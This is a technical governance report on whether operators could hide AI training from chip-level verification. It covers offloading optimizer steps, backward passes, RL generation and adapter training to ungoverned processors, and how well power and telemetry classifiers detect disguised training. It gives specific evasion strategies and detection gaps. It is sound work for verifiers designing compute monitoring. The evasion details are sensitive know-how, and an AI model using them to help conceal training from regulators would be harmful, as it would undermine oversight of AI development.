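Many servers still use PCIe. Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation*, found that ZeRO-Offload kept the GPU only 63% busy when training GPT-2, compared with over 80% without offloading. In their system, MemFerry, the GPU computes some layers directly from weights in host memory while the weights for other layers are being transferred. They tested it on V100s and A100s with PCIe 3.0 and models of at most 6.7 billion parameters, and its advantage shrank as the models grew. They also adapted it to Huawei's CloudMatrix384, where a 13-billion-parameter model's training steps were up to 21% shorter than with DeepSpeed, the Microsoft training library that includes ZeRO-Offload.

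| System | Test hardware and year | Baseline | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeRO-Offload | One V100, 2021 | PyTorch without offloading | 40 TFLOP/s with 10 billion parameters, against 30 with 1.4 billion | *ZeRO-Offload* |
| Deep Optimizer States | Four H100s, 2024 | ZeRO-3 Offload | 75 TFLOP/s against about 30, with 20 billion parameters | Maurya and colleagues |
| SuperOffload | One GH200, 2025 | ZeRO-Offload | Twice as fast on average, at most 2.5 times | Lian and colleagues |
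| SuperOffload | One GH200, 2025 | PyTorch without offloading | Up to 67% faster | Lian and colleagues |
| MemFerry | One V100 or A100, 2026 | DeepSpeed's ZeRO-Offload | 32% faster on average, at most 68% | Yao and colleagues |
| MemFerry | Eight A100s, 2026 | DeepSpeed's ZeRO-Offload | 28% faster | Yao and colleagues |

Most of these baselines are other offloading systems, so the large multiples mainly show how slow the earlier software was. All the tests in the table used one to eight GPUs.

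### When the cost is small

Maurya and colleagues' measurements allow a rough estimate for the reference run, assuming the 1,024 governed chips sit in 128 servers of eight, each with host CPUs like theirs. Each host would take 0.07 seconds to update its 547 million parameters and 0.05 seconds to copy them back. Even if nothing overlapped, this would add less than 3% to a 4.1-second step, or about eight days to the 283 days the run needs to reach 10^25 operations. With a Grace CPU next to every chip, the update itself would take about 5 milliseconds.

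Batch size makes the biggest difference. At 400,000 tokens per step instead of 4 million, the passes would take 0.41 seconds and the update would still take 0.12 seconds, adding almost 30%. Maurya and colleagues' main tests used four sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, so the update took up much of the running time. When they added more GPUs, and therefore more text per step, their maximum speedup over ZeRO-3 Offload fell from 4.4 times to 2.5 times, partly because the passes took longer.

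The overhead is therefore large for someone fine-tuning a model with small batches on a few GPUs, but small for the big pretraining runs that compute thresholds are meant to cover.

The overhead of offloading activations doesn't fall in the same way, because every extra token produces more of them. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports trying it for mixture-of-experts models and deciding against it. Eight GPUs would have sent about 3 TB/s into host memory, more than a two-CPU server can absorb over any link.

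An operator could also run the update on ungoverned servers elsewhere. With the one-step delay, the update can take a whole step, so four servers with CPUs like those in Maurya and colleagues' tests could handle all 70 billion parameters if the network were fast enough. The optimizer state would fit in one server with as much system memory as the machine in the 2021 *ZeRO-Offload* tests, which had 1.5 TB. Neither the price nor the supply of processors would stop an operator from moving the optimizer step.

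An honest operator with 1,024 chips would have little reason to offload, though, since it would free only 1% of each chip's memory. Larger models change this only slightly. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* puts the optimizer state of a 405-billion-parameter model at about 4,860 GB, or 4.7 GB per chip on the same cluster. A verifier could reasonably ask an operator of this size why it offloads, whereas a team with 16 chips would have an obvious reason.

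### What the verifier loses

| Evidence on the governed chips | Amount in the reference run | After the optimizer step moves |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer state in memory | 840 GB | Gone |
| Optimizer computation | About 3 milliseconds per step | Gone, or partly gone |
| Attested record of each update | One per step | Incomplete |
| Forward and backward passes | 1.68×10^18 operations per step | Unchanged |
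| Current weights | 140 GB, new at every step | Still present |
| Gradients | 140 GB per step | Still computed there |

Losing the memory footprint matters mostly on small clusters. With 16 chips, the reference model's optimizer state would take up 52 GB of memory on each chip, which would be a strong sign of training to a verifier who could read memory use. With 1,024 chips, the sign is so weak that losing it makes little difference.

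The optimizer's computation is a bigger loss, since Gargiulo and Kulp found that the update is the most distinctive phase of training in a chip's power draw. But simple offloading can replace that sign with another, because governed chips that wait for their hosts pause for roughly 0.12 seconds at every step, more than 40 times as long as the update would have taken on the chips. Avoiding the pause would require the delayed update or something like SuperOffload.

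The fastest systems also leave part of the update on the accelerator. Deep Optimizer States runs half of it on the GPUs, and SuperOffload updates the last few groups of parameters there. An operator who wanted no optimizer computation on the governed chips would have to switch these features off. In Lian and colleagues' test with a 5-billion-parameter model, SuperOffload ran at 209 TFLOP/s with this feature off and 239 with it on, a loss of 12%. The loss would be smaller in a run with large batches, where the update takes a smaller share of each step.

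The third loss is the record of how the model changed. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe what a complete record could look like. For every step, their software signs fingerprints of the training data and of the weights and optimizer state before and after the update. A verifier repeats randomly chosen steps to check that they produce the recorded result. On a 2-billion-parameter model, this added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory.

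Such a check needs the optimizer state, because the same gradient produces different weights depending on Adam's averages. If the host performs the update, a governed chip can only attest to the data it processed, the gradients it sent out and the weights it received. The verifier can't confirm that those weights follow from those gradients. The host might have mixed in gradients that other chips computed on text the operator never declared. The verifier would still know that the governed chips were training, but not whether they did all of the training or what data shaped the final model.

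This gap is easier to close than the others. The update takes little arithmetic, so a verifier with the host's optimizer state could easily repeat it. Adam's averages depend only on past gradients, so a verifier could also reconstruct them from a full record of the gradients, although that record would grow by 140 GB at every step. Liu and Sharma's own software handles optimizer state with methods taken from offloading systems, so a signed record doesn't require the optimizer to stay on the accelerator.

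The system does require trust in the software that signs the record. Liu and Sharma rely on a disguised program that they assume the trainer cannot forge or modify. That assumption may be reasonable for the system's intended users, researchers who want to prove their results to one another. The program is a much weaker safeguard against a state that owns the machines, and a verifier dealing with such a state would want attestation to cover the host as well.

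### What stays on the governed chips

When the optimizer step moves to the host, the forward and backward passes stay on the governed chips, along with practically all of the arithmetic. For a run of 10^25 operations, a verifier who counted only operations on governed chips would miss 5×10^18, or one in two million. Moving the optimizer step therefore does not help bring a run under a compute threshold. The governed chips also still use the extra energy that Rahman and Tajdari look for, because they still run the backward pass.

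The chips also still need the current weights to run the forward or backward pass. ZeRO-Infinity, MemFerry and one mode of SuperOffload store some or all of the weights in host memory, but the GPU still has to read them as it works through the layers. In the reference run, the weights change every 4.1 seconds, whereas an ordinary inference service uses the same weights for one request after another.

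A verifier could look for that change directly. Liu and Sharma's fingerprint multiplies each weight matrix by a small fixed matrix and hashes the result, and it is quick enough to compute at every update. It needs no optimizer state, so a governed chip could produce it even if the update happened elsewhere. A series of different fingerprints would show that someone was updating the model, but not how.

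Finally, the chips still compute a gradient for every parameter, and with ZeRO-Offload they still average the gradients among themselves before sending them to the hosts. Inference involves no such exchange. An operator could move the averaging to the hosts too, but then every group of chips that processes its own share of the batch would have to send a full set of gradients, so the traffic to the hosts would grow with the number of groups.

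## Reinforcement learning and adapter fine-tuning as harder cases

In pretraining, governed chips can raise a hidden cluster's speed by at most 50%, because the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. The proportions are different in two common methods of further training. In reinforcement learning (RL), most chip time goes to generating text, which is inference. In adapter fine-tuning, the original weights stay fixed, so about half of the backward pass is unnecessary.

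### How reinforcement learning divides the work

In RL, a model attempts problems and learns from its scores. *DORA* (2026), a paper on RL software, divides each training step into three stages. The model first generates responses to a batch of prompts. The software then scores them, for example by checking a final answer or running tests on code. Finally, a trainer computes gradients from the scored responses and updates the weights. In GRPO, a common method, the model answers each prompt several times, and the update makes responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

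Generation and training can run on separate machines. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way in *INTELLECT-2*. Their company, Prime Intellect, ran the trainer on a central cluster while outside contributors generated responses on their own machines, which could include consumer graphics cards.

In reinforcement learning, the trainer runs its own forward pass before the backward pass, so it needs only the text and its scores. A step of INTELLECT-2 used 4,096 responses of at most 32,000 tokens, which is at most about half a gigabyte of text at 4 bytes per token. In pretraining, governed chips are useful only if they send activations, which come to about 105 TB per step in the reference run.

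Generation needs more chips than training in RL, even though a token takes only 2N operations to generate and 6N to train on. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a proposal for limiting data center traffic, calculates that memory bandwidth limits generation speed. The chip has to read the weights again for each new token in a batch of responses, so much of its arithmetic capacity goes unused. RL also discards many responses. If every response to a prompt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from them, so Jaghouar and colleagues kept generating until they had a full batch of useful ones.

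### Published shares

Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation took 4.5 times as much compute as training. For a later model, *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) used 60 servers with eight H200s each, 44 of them for generation and 16 for training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller setup with 16 GPUs for generation and 8 for training. One experiment in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) split its GPUs evenly, with 12 for each.

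Counting chips can understate generation's share of compute, because training servers often sit idle while waiting for generated text. In *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, the 32-billion-parameter model used 20 servers for generation and 8 for training, but the training servers were idle 75% of the time. These figures imply a compute ratio of 10 to 1, although the report gives about 5 to 1. For the 7-billion-parameter model, which used seven servers for generation and two for training, the same calculation matches the report's ratio of 14 to 1.

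| Model | Generation per unit of training | Basis | Greatest speed relative to hidden chips alone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2, 32 billion parameters | 4.5 | Reported operations | 5.5 | Jaghouar and colleagues |
| INTELLECT-3, 106 billion | 2.75 | Chips assigned | 3.75 | Senghaas and colleagues |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | About 5 | Reported compute in use | 6 | *Olmo 3* |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | About 14 | Reported compute in use | 15 | *Olmo 3* |
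| Instella-MoE | 2 | Chips assigned | 3 | *Instella-MoE Technical Report* |

### The capacity bound with generation included

Suppose generating text takes g times as much chip time as training on it. Hidden chips working alone must do 1 + g units of work per unit of training. If governed chips generate all the text, the hidden chips do only one unit, so the run can go up to 1 + g times as fast.

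With help from governed chips, an RL run that would take the hidden chips a year alone could finish in 2.2 months at INTELLECT-2's ratio, or 3.2 months at INTELLECT-3's. An equivalent pretraining run would take eight months. The governed chips would also do much more of the work in RL. The operator with 54 hidden chips could keep about 243 governed chips busy in a run like INTELLECT-2, but only 27 in pretraining.

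These gains require both groups to work at the same time, and the hidden chips need enough memory for the optimizer state.

Whether this defeats a rule depends on which computation the rule limits. In a run like INTELLECT-2, the governed chips would perform 82% of the operations, so a limit on all computation would still apply to most of the run. A limit on training alone would apply to none of it if the verifier recorded those operations as ordinary inference. An operator could instead run the trainer on governed chips and generation elsewhere. The verifier would then see the training, but would count only 18% of the compute.

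### How old the generating model may become

If generation and training run at the same time, some responses come from an older version of the model than the one the trainer is updating. *DORA* expresses the limit on this gap as v(θ) − v(w) ≤ K, where v(θ) is the version number of the weights in training, v(w) is the version number of the weights that generated the response, and K is the largest gap the operator allows.

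A short delay between generating responses and training on them seems harmless. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that training with responses up to four steps old gave the same rewards as training without delay. Their main run used responses at least two steps old, and each step contained eight weight updates. They argue that delaying responses is safer than delaying gradients, as ZeRO-Offload does, because a slightly outdated model can still write a correct solution.

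Senghaas and colleagues loaded new weights into the chips generating responses while responses were still in progress, so one response could come from several versions of the model. They discarded any response that involved more than eight versions, which cover a little over three hours at about 1,500 seconds per step. Waiting for responses to finish before loading new weights more than doubled the step time.

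Longer delays cause problems. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that raising the number of updates per batch of responses from 4 to 16 made an 8-billion-parameter model less accurate with every algorithm tested. The decline may also be sudden. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), repeated runs followed nearly identical curves and then all collapsed at the same batch.

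Better algorithms could relax the limit. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) tested mixture-of-experts models with up to eight updates per batch. Training stayed stable when the software limited the size of each policy change and reused the expert choices made during generation. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found that old responses remain useful and the damage comes mainly from updates that penalize text the current model would rarely write.

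With the methods these teams used, the chips doing the generation need new weights every few minutes or hours. That is much less often than in the reference run, which updates every 4.1 seconds, but probably much more often than an ordinary inference service changes its model. A verifier shouldn't treat any particular interval as a permanent limit.

### What adapters remove from the backward pass

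The most popular kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two small matrices, so that W′ = W + γBA, where γ is a constant. If W is d × d, then B is d × r and A is r × d, where the rank r is usually far smaller than d.

With x again as the layer's input and g as the gradient at its output, the backward pass changes as follows.

- The weight gradient gxᵀ disappears, because W no longer changes.
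- The input gradient Wᵀg remains, because earlier layers need it to train their own adapters.
- The software computes small gradients for A and B instead.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts 3d² multiply-adds per token for full training and 2d² + 6dr for LoRA. At the reference run's width (d) of 8,192 and a rank (r) of 16, LoRA reduces the count per square matrix from 201 million to 135 million, or by about one third. It doesn't reduce the computation for attention, which has no weight gradients to remove.

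In adapter fine-tuning, the forward and backward passes each take about 2N operations per token. Hidden processors that receive all the activations from governed chips do only the backward pass, which cuts their work from 4N to 2N and can double their speed. If they recompute the activations instead, they do the full 4N and gain nothing, as in pretraining.

Ordinary adapter fine-tuning often takes too little compute for offloading to matter. Training adapters for the reference model on 100 million tokens takes 2.8×10^19 operations, or about 19 hours on one chip at 400 TFLOP/s, if the chip can hold or stream the weights. An operator with one ungoverned accelerator could run the whole job without the governed chips.

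But adapters can't replace pretraining. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns less efficiently than full training when the dataset exceeds the adapter's capacity, and sometimes handles large batches less well.

### How far gradients and optimizer state shrink

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) count seven matrices per layer that normally get adapters, or 560 in a model with 80 layers. With the dimensions of Llama 3.1-70B, each unit of adapter rank adds 12.9 million parameters.

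| Item | Full training | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in training | 70 billion | 207 million | 12.9 million |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 140 GB | 0.41 GB | 26 MB |
| Optimizer state, including master copy | 840 GB | 2.5 GB | 155 MB |
| Original weights, 16-bit | 140 GB | 140 GB | 140 GB |

The CPUs of one server could update a rank-16 adapter in about 0.03 seconds at the speed Maurya and colleagues measured. Adapter fine-tuning barely shrinks the activations, though, because the gradient for the adapter matrix A still depends on the layer's input x.

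Memory is therefore a much weaker sign of training. Thinking Machines notes that full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many accelerators as generating text with the same model, while LoRA needs only slightly more memory than generation. LoRA's backward pass still runs through the layers in reverse, but it takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, rather than twice as much as in full fine-tuning. This weakens the energy signature that Rahman and Tajdari rely on.

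RL can work with very small adapters. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full training in RL experiments on mathematics even at rank 1. They attribute this to how little information each response's score provides, roughly one bit. In one experiment, 10,000 problems with 32 responses each provided at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model had 3 million parameters.

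Morris and colleagues reduced the adapter further, to 13 parameters in 26 bytes. With it, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The paper gives the starting score as 76% in one place and 88% in another, so the improvement may have been only a few points. Training 196 parameters achieved 87% of full training's average gain across six mathematics benchmarks (GSM8K and five harder ones), which is more convincing. All of this evidence comes from mathematics and fairly small models, so it may not carry over to broader RL training.

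Combining the two methods raises the capacity bound again. If LoRA cuts the trainer's work by a third, INTELLECT-2's ratio of 4.5 becomes 6.75, and governed chips could make a hidden trainer up to 7.75 times as fast as it would be alone.

### What a scheme would have to cover

A scheme would first have to find the trainer, which may be a small part of the whole system. The trainer used 27% of the chips in INTELLECT-3, and an adapter trainer could be a single server. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could exclude chips from its checks on AI development if they are in fixed groups that are impractical for training. But those chips could still generate text for RL, so excluding them would be unsafe unless the verifier also knew what happened to their output.

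Existing designs mostly leave this problem for later. Scher and Thiergart focus on pretraining and say that agreements may eventually need to cover post-training and inference. Lucid Computing excludes RL and fine-tuning inside a single pod (a group of accelerators with fast internal links and limited outside links) from its claims and leaves them to later checks that repeat the computation. Ansari warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for governance.

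The scheme would also need to identify the weights that each generating chip loads, and the amount of traffic is a poor guide to them. INTELLECT-2 sent 62 GB at each step, but *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an RL update often leaves more than 99% of the weights unchanged, and estimates that sending only the changes takes about a hundredth of the data. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that RL uses very small learning rates, so most changes are too small to alter a 16-bit weight. These changes accumulate in the trainer's more precise master copy.

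INTELLECT-2 already kept some of the records a verifier would want. Each generating machine checked a hash of the weights it received and produced a compact record of its computation, which slowed generation by about 1%. Trusted machines used those records to confirm that the contributor had run the right model. The designers wanted to protect an honest trainer from dishonest contributors, whereas a verifier has to consider that one operator may control both the trainer and the contributors.

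Adapters need their own records because a fingerprint of the original weights, like the one Liu and Sharma compute, stays the same if the server keeps the adapter separate. New adapters are also normal in honest inference, since one server can hold many and use different ones for different requests. A verifier would therefore need to know where each adapter came from and treat each new version as a new model.

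Finally, the scheme has to account for the generated text. In INTELLECT-3, a lightweight program on a CPU collected the responses and passed them to the trainer. The chips that generated them ran standard inference software with added commands for loading weights, and also answered test questions during training. Many responses to one prompt could suggest training, but *Olmo 3* also reports sampling 32 answers per problem in its evaluations on AIME, a mathematics competition. To distinguish training from evaluation, a verifier has to examine the host for evidence of where the text goes.

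Sometimes the chips that generate training data receive no updated weights from the training run. The Olmo 3 team trained its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 2.3 million examples, many with responses written by other models, including DeepSeek R1. Chips that generate such data can keep the same weights throughout, so their only connection to the training run is that their text is used in it.

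## What the governed chip still reveals

A chip that does only part of a training step still draws power, uses memory and produces heat, and a verifier can measure all three without knowing where the rest of the step runs. Researchers have tested such measurements against many ways of disguising training, but not against offloading. How much the measurements would reveal about offloading depends on which signs of training disappear from the chip when part of the work moves elsewhere.

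### Nine readings, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari published the broadest of these tests in June 2026. They used nine readings that Nvidia's GPUs provide through standard management software. Two show how busy the processor and its memory are, and the others are memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the amounts of data sent and received over PCIe. Reading them once a second doesn't slow the chip down, and they contain none of the user's data.

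The study covers 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to Nvidia's B200 data center chip. It lists 162 different workloads, although its breakdown by category adds up to 149. Training accounted for 867 runs, 421 of them disguised. Another 352 runs were inference, and 185 were unrelated work such as physics simulation, rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier is a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that vote. It uses 166 statistics from each 30-second window, such as the average power, how much the power varies and whether the pattern repeats. On runs they had not used to fit it, the classifier labeled 98.2% of windows correctly. It flagged 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others.

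At that rate, it would flag about 31 chips at any moment in a cluster of 1,024 running only inference. A stricter threshold would flag fewer of these chips but miss more training.

The classifier worked well on new hardware. When fitted to eight GPU models and tested on the ninth, it was at least 99.4% accurate.

### Disguises the classifier had not met

The 98.2% figure comes from a classifier trained on examples of every kind of disguise, but a real operator might invent a new one. Rahman and Tajdari therefore sorted the disguises into 20 families. For each family, they trained the classifier on all the other data and tested it on that family.

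The families were developed over five rounds, and the classifier was improved after each. In the last round, the attacker could inspect the previous round's classifier. Average detection was 92.2% across all 20 families, or 95.2% without the two that used this knowledge. Detection was below 90% for five families.

| Category of disguise | Detection when left out |
|---|---|
| Adapter fine-tuning mixed with inference, with inside knowledge | 42.6% |
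| Low utilization | 59.1% |
| Automatically controlled utilization | 80.4% |
| Training mixed with inference | 87.3% |
| Full fine-tuning mixed with inference, with inside knowledge | 87.4% |
| Each of the other 15 families | 93.9 to 100% |

Once the classifier had examples of a family, it detected all of that family's runs. The low figures therefore reflect its performance on families it had no examples of, and a verifier could raise the figures by collecting more examples.

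Long runs also help the verifier. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds. If errors fell at random, the classifier would flag about 1,230 of these windows at a detection rate of 42.6%, compared with about 90 for honest work. But the errors probably cluster. The 42.6% is also an average over three variants, and a verifier might hardly ever detect the best one.

None of the 20 families moved gradients or optimizer steps to another processor, so any conclusion about offloading must be inferred from tests of other disguises. The most similar are four families that spread training over several GPUs in one server, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of each. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this partly to the distinctive traffic between GPUs. But none of the nine readings measures NVLink, which carries most of this traffic in their data center servers, so the classifier presumably picked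 up the traffic's effects on power and utilization.

The tests were also small compared with the runs that governments want to monitor. No experiment used more than one server of eight GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to be at least as recognizable because they need so much communication. The disguises changed only ordinary PyTorch programs, not the low-level code that runs on the chip.

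### The energy argument

Rahman and Tajdari also give a physical reason to expect monitoring to work. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, so it should use about three times as much energy for the same text. An operator can spread that energy over a longer time or train on less text, but can't avoid using the extra energy if the model is still learning. Rahman and Tajdari therefore expect energy use to become a more important sign of training as operators learn to fake the others.

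The argument concerns energy per token, so to apply it the verifier needs a reliable count of the tokens the chip processed. None of the nine readings provides one. Each chip in the reference run trains on about 3,900 tokens in a 4.1-second step. If it ran only forward passes at the same rate of computation, it would process about 11,700 tokens in that time and use roughly the same energy.

It also needs to know how the chip processed them. Generating text in small batches leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused, so an honest service can use more energy per token than training does.

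The energy needed for each operation also varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that a 16-bit operation on Nvidia A100 GPUs took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the values of the numbers. This is a twofold range, while the energy argument relies on a factor of three. Across all the number formats they tested, the range was about 25-fold.

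They then calculated how much undeclared computation a power meter could fail to rule out, as a fraction of the chip's capacity in its declared number format. If the verifier had a perfect meter and could check the declared format, the limit was 1.16. It can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster format than the declared one. In an experiment, a run with hidden work used the same energy as one without it and concealed 0.41 of the chip's capacity. For hidden work in 16-bit formats, the more likely choice for training a large model, the calculated limit was 0.66.

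Energy measurements would be much more informative if the verifier reran the declared work on its own hardware and knew the original chip's clock speed. The general limit would then fall to 0.34, or to 0.059 with added assumptions about the type of hidden work and the chip's background power. However, Kimpson and colleagues know of no deployable way to obtain a trustworthy clock reading, and without one, rerunning the work barely helps.

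Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy figures do not settle the question, because their classifier doesn't depend mainly on total energy. In the version they propose to deploy, the part that separates training from inference uses changes in power and memory readings over time and ignores their absolute levels.

With offloading, the more basic question is how much of the arithmetic stays on the governed chip.

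| Work that leaves the governed chip | Operations per token that stay | Relative to an inference forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 6N | 3 times |
| Optimizer step | 6N | 3 times |
| Weight gradients and optimizer step | 4N | 2 times |
| Backward pass and optimizer step | 2N | The same |

### After the optimizer step has moved

Memory-only offloading should make little difference to these methods, apart from lower memory use and more traffic over the host link.

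Moving the optimizer step should make little difference to the nine slow readings either. On the governed chips, the reference run's update takes about 3 milliseconds of a 4.1-second step, so fewer than one reading in a thousand would fall during it. The chips would still alternate between forward and backward passes and use the energy that both require.

Rahman and Tajdari's tests of gradient accumulation provide some indirect evidence that forward and backward passes alone may be enough to identify training. Gradient accumulation makes updates rarer because the chip runs several passes before each one. The classifier detected every run in this family, even when it had no examples of it. However, the chips in these tests still ran some updates.

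Optimizer offloading would add two signs. PCIe readings would show gradients going out and new weights coming back at every step, though they might miss this traffic on a GH200, where it uses NVLink-C2C. A chip that waited for its host would also pause at regular intervals. Neither sign would prove a violation, since honest offloading produces both, but a verifier could compare them with what the operator had declared.

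Offloading the optimizer step would remove more of the signal from faster sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current in a GPU's power cables about ten million times a second, fast enough to pick out individual updates, and each of their training recordings contained at least one complete update. Kimpson likewise counted a window as training only if it contained a complete optimizer step. The detection rates in both studies therefore apply to chips that run the optimizer themselves.

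Gargiulo and Kulp's hardest case was adapter fine-tuning mixed with inference. Their classifier detected only 48 to 88% of it when it had no examples of that disguise. Adding a rule that looks for the short, deep dip in current during an update raised detection to at least 98%. If the update ran on the host, the dip would disappear and that improvement might be lost.

The pause while the chip waited for its host might not trigger the rule, even though current would fall then too. Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule to reject idle periods, which have a different mix of frequencies from updates. A verifier who expected optimizer offloading would need a separate test for regular pauses, and the fastest offloading systems would leave few pauses to detect.

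Kimpson's method may be less sensitive to the change, because it compares the chip's current with recordings of declared work instead of trying to detect training. If a chip declared to be doing inference ran backward passes, its current would probably still not match the recordings, whether or not it also ran the optimizer, but nobody has tested this.

The same approach could help when an operator declares a training run but conceals that other processors contribute to it. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, reports a single-GPU test of a model fitted only to power traces from training Llama language models. Traces from training Qwen, a different family of language models, were close to this reference. Traces from inference and from training an image classifier were much farther away, and those from training BERT, an older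 kind of language model, were near the boundary.

Incomplete training steps might also differ measurably from complete ones. But leaving out the optimizer probably makes a smaller difference than any the workshop study measured, especially when batches are large.

### After the backward pass has moved

If the backward pass runs elsewhere, the governed chip uses about as much energy per token as it would to read a prompt, so the verifier can't use energy to distinguish training from reading a prompt. Other processors use the extra energy. Even with a perfect power meter on the governed chip and an exact count of tokens, the verifier would see no discrepancy.

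Patterns over time would probably not help much either. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded inference on chips running forward passes over 512-token sequences, with the same batch sizes as in training and no text generation. A governed chip whose backward pass had been offloaded would run almost the same workload. Their classifier should therefore label that workload as inference, which would be accurate for that chip.

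Another possible sign is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Rahman and Tajdari measured it for 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, and 101 of them (35.3%) fell within the range of training. Prompt processing with 32-bit numbers matched training almost exactly, while text generation was very different from it.

They concluded that a verifier has to look at changes over time, since no fixed range of arithmetic intensity separates training from everything else. That is reasonable for ordinary training but less useful here, because removing the backward pass also removes the alternation that makes those changes distinctive. Nine of the 286 configurations ran only the forward part of a training workload, which they call the closest neighbor to training. The experiment measured the arithmetic intensity of these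 nine but did not test how the classifier would label them.

A classifier might still raise an alarm, but the alarm might not help the verifier. Kimpson tested two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. The one fitted to both ordinary workloads and disguised training labeled every window of honest prompt processing as training, while the one fitted only to ordinary workloads did so for 2.4% of windows. A verifier couldn't use the first classifier's alarms to tell which of the chips processing prompts were helping to train a model.

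The mix of work may be more informative, because processing prompts and generating text load a chip differently. When Kimpson used only text generation to fit the detector and set its alarm threshold, the detector flagged all prompt processing. If an operator declared an ordinary chat service, a verifier could investigate chips that processed prompts for hours but generated almost no text.

Such an alarm would mean only that the work differed from the declaration. Kimpson's monitor was also in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. Some honest AI jobs also consist almost entirely of forward passes, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) note in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that bulk evaluation may even have a training-like rhythm. Training's rhythm is faint on a single card. When they measured ordinary training on one A100, the rhythm changed the power draw by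 only about 0.4%.

The governed chips would also stop averaging gradients, because they would no longer compute any. Rahman and Tajdari's reason for expecting large training runs to be recognizable would then apply mainly to the ungoverned processors.

Of the nine readings, outgoing PCIe traffic seems the most likely to help. An inference service sends out a small amount of text, while this kind of offloading requires the chip to send activations, which in most servers would cross PCIe on the way to the host or the network card. None of Rahman and Tajdari's disguises required such a transfer, so their results do not show how much this reading would help the classifier.

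If only the weight gradients and optimizer step moved to another processor, the governed chip would still run the forward and backward passes, and its work should remain fairly recognizable as training. A chip that generates text for reinforcement learning does only inference, so better monitoring of that chip would not reveal the training.

### Power used by the rest of the machine

Rahman and Tajdari also measured how much power the rest of the computer used. They plugged a desktop with an RTX 5080 into a smart plug, recorded its total power during 49 workloads, and subtracted the GPU's reported power. The difference was 68 to 80 watts during ordinary machine learning and scientific work, and 180 to 230 watts during four families of disguise that kept the CPU busy.

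The GPU's own readings showed none of this extra power. The CPU activity came from the disguises and not from an optimizer, but the result suggests that a verifier could notice an optimizer running on the host by measuring the whole server's power.

This would work better for small runs than for large ones. In the reference run, each server's CPUs would spend about 0.07 seconds of a 4.1-second step on the update. Even if they drew an extra 500 watts during that time, the server's average power would rise by less than 9 watts, while its eight GPUs draw several kilowatts. With batches of 400,000 tokens, the CPUs would be busy for about 13% of each step, and the same extra draw would raise average power by roughly 65 watts.

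A meter that can detect individual bursts would be more useful for the reference run than one that reports averages. It could show whether CPU power rises at the end of every training step, while the GPUs wait. Ordinary host work, such as loading data, could produce similar bursts, so the verifier would still need to know what normally runs on the host.

The location of the other processors matters more for the backward pass. If they were in the same server, the server's power draw would be well above what the governed chips reported. If they were in another building, a meter on the declared server would not measure their power.

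### When the operator controls the readings

The verifier normally receives a GPU's readings through software on the host. In an offloading scheme, the operator already uses that host to run or coordinate the hidden work, and could also make it report false readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore assume that the readings travel along a path the operator can't alter, that signatures prevent substitution or replay, and that the monitoring software has been proven genuine. Kimpson and colleagues write that the protected reading paths and attested firmware needed for this do not yet exist.

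External sensors avoid that problem but require physical access. In February 2026, Monfared and colleagues tried another approach in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, for cases where the verifier trusts neither the host nor the GPU. The verifier sends the chip a task with an unpredictable input and measures how long the answer takes. Other work on the chip delays the answer by competing for the same resources.

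One set of experiments used three kinds of computation: puzzles that the chip solves by trying many inputs in parallel, calculations that it must do in sequence, and large matrix multiplications that occupy the units used for AI. All three took longer when a language model was running on the same chip. The researchers tested only inference, so the results show that such tasks can detect competing work, but not that they can identify training. The researchers also set no alarm thresholds and reported no error rates.

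Their fourth test checks the chip's memory. The verifier fills a large part of it with random data (60 GB in the test on an H100), then at random times requests a calculation that requires many scattered reads of that data. When the researchers kept the data in the host's memory instead, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. Running a 72-billion-parameter model also pushed some of the data off the chip and caused a visible delay.

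This test limits how much memory the operator can use for other work, but offloading can make the test easier to pass. Suppose the reference model trained on 16 chips with 80 GB each. Its weights, gradients and optimizer state would take 70 GB per chip, leaving too little room for the verifier's 60 GB of data. If the host held the gradients and optimizer state, the weights would take about 9 GB per chip. The verifier's data would then fit, with about 11 GB left for activations and everything else.

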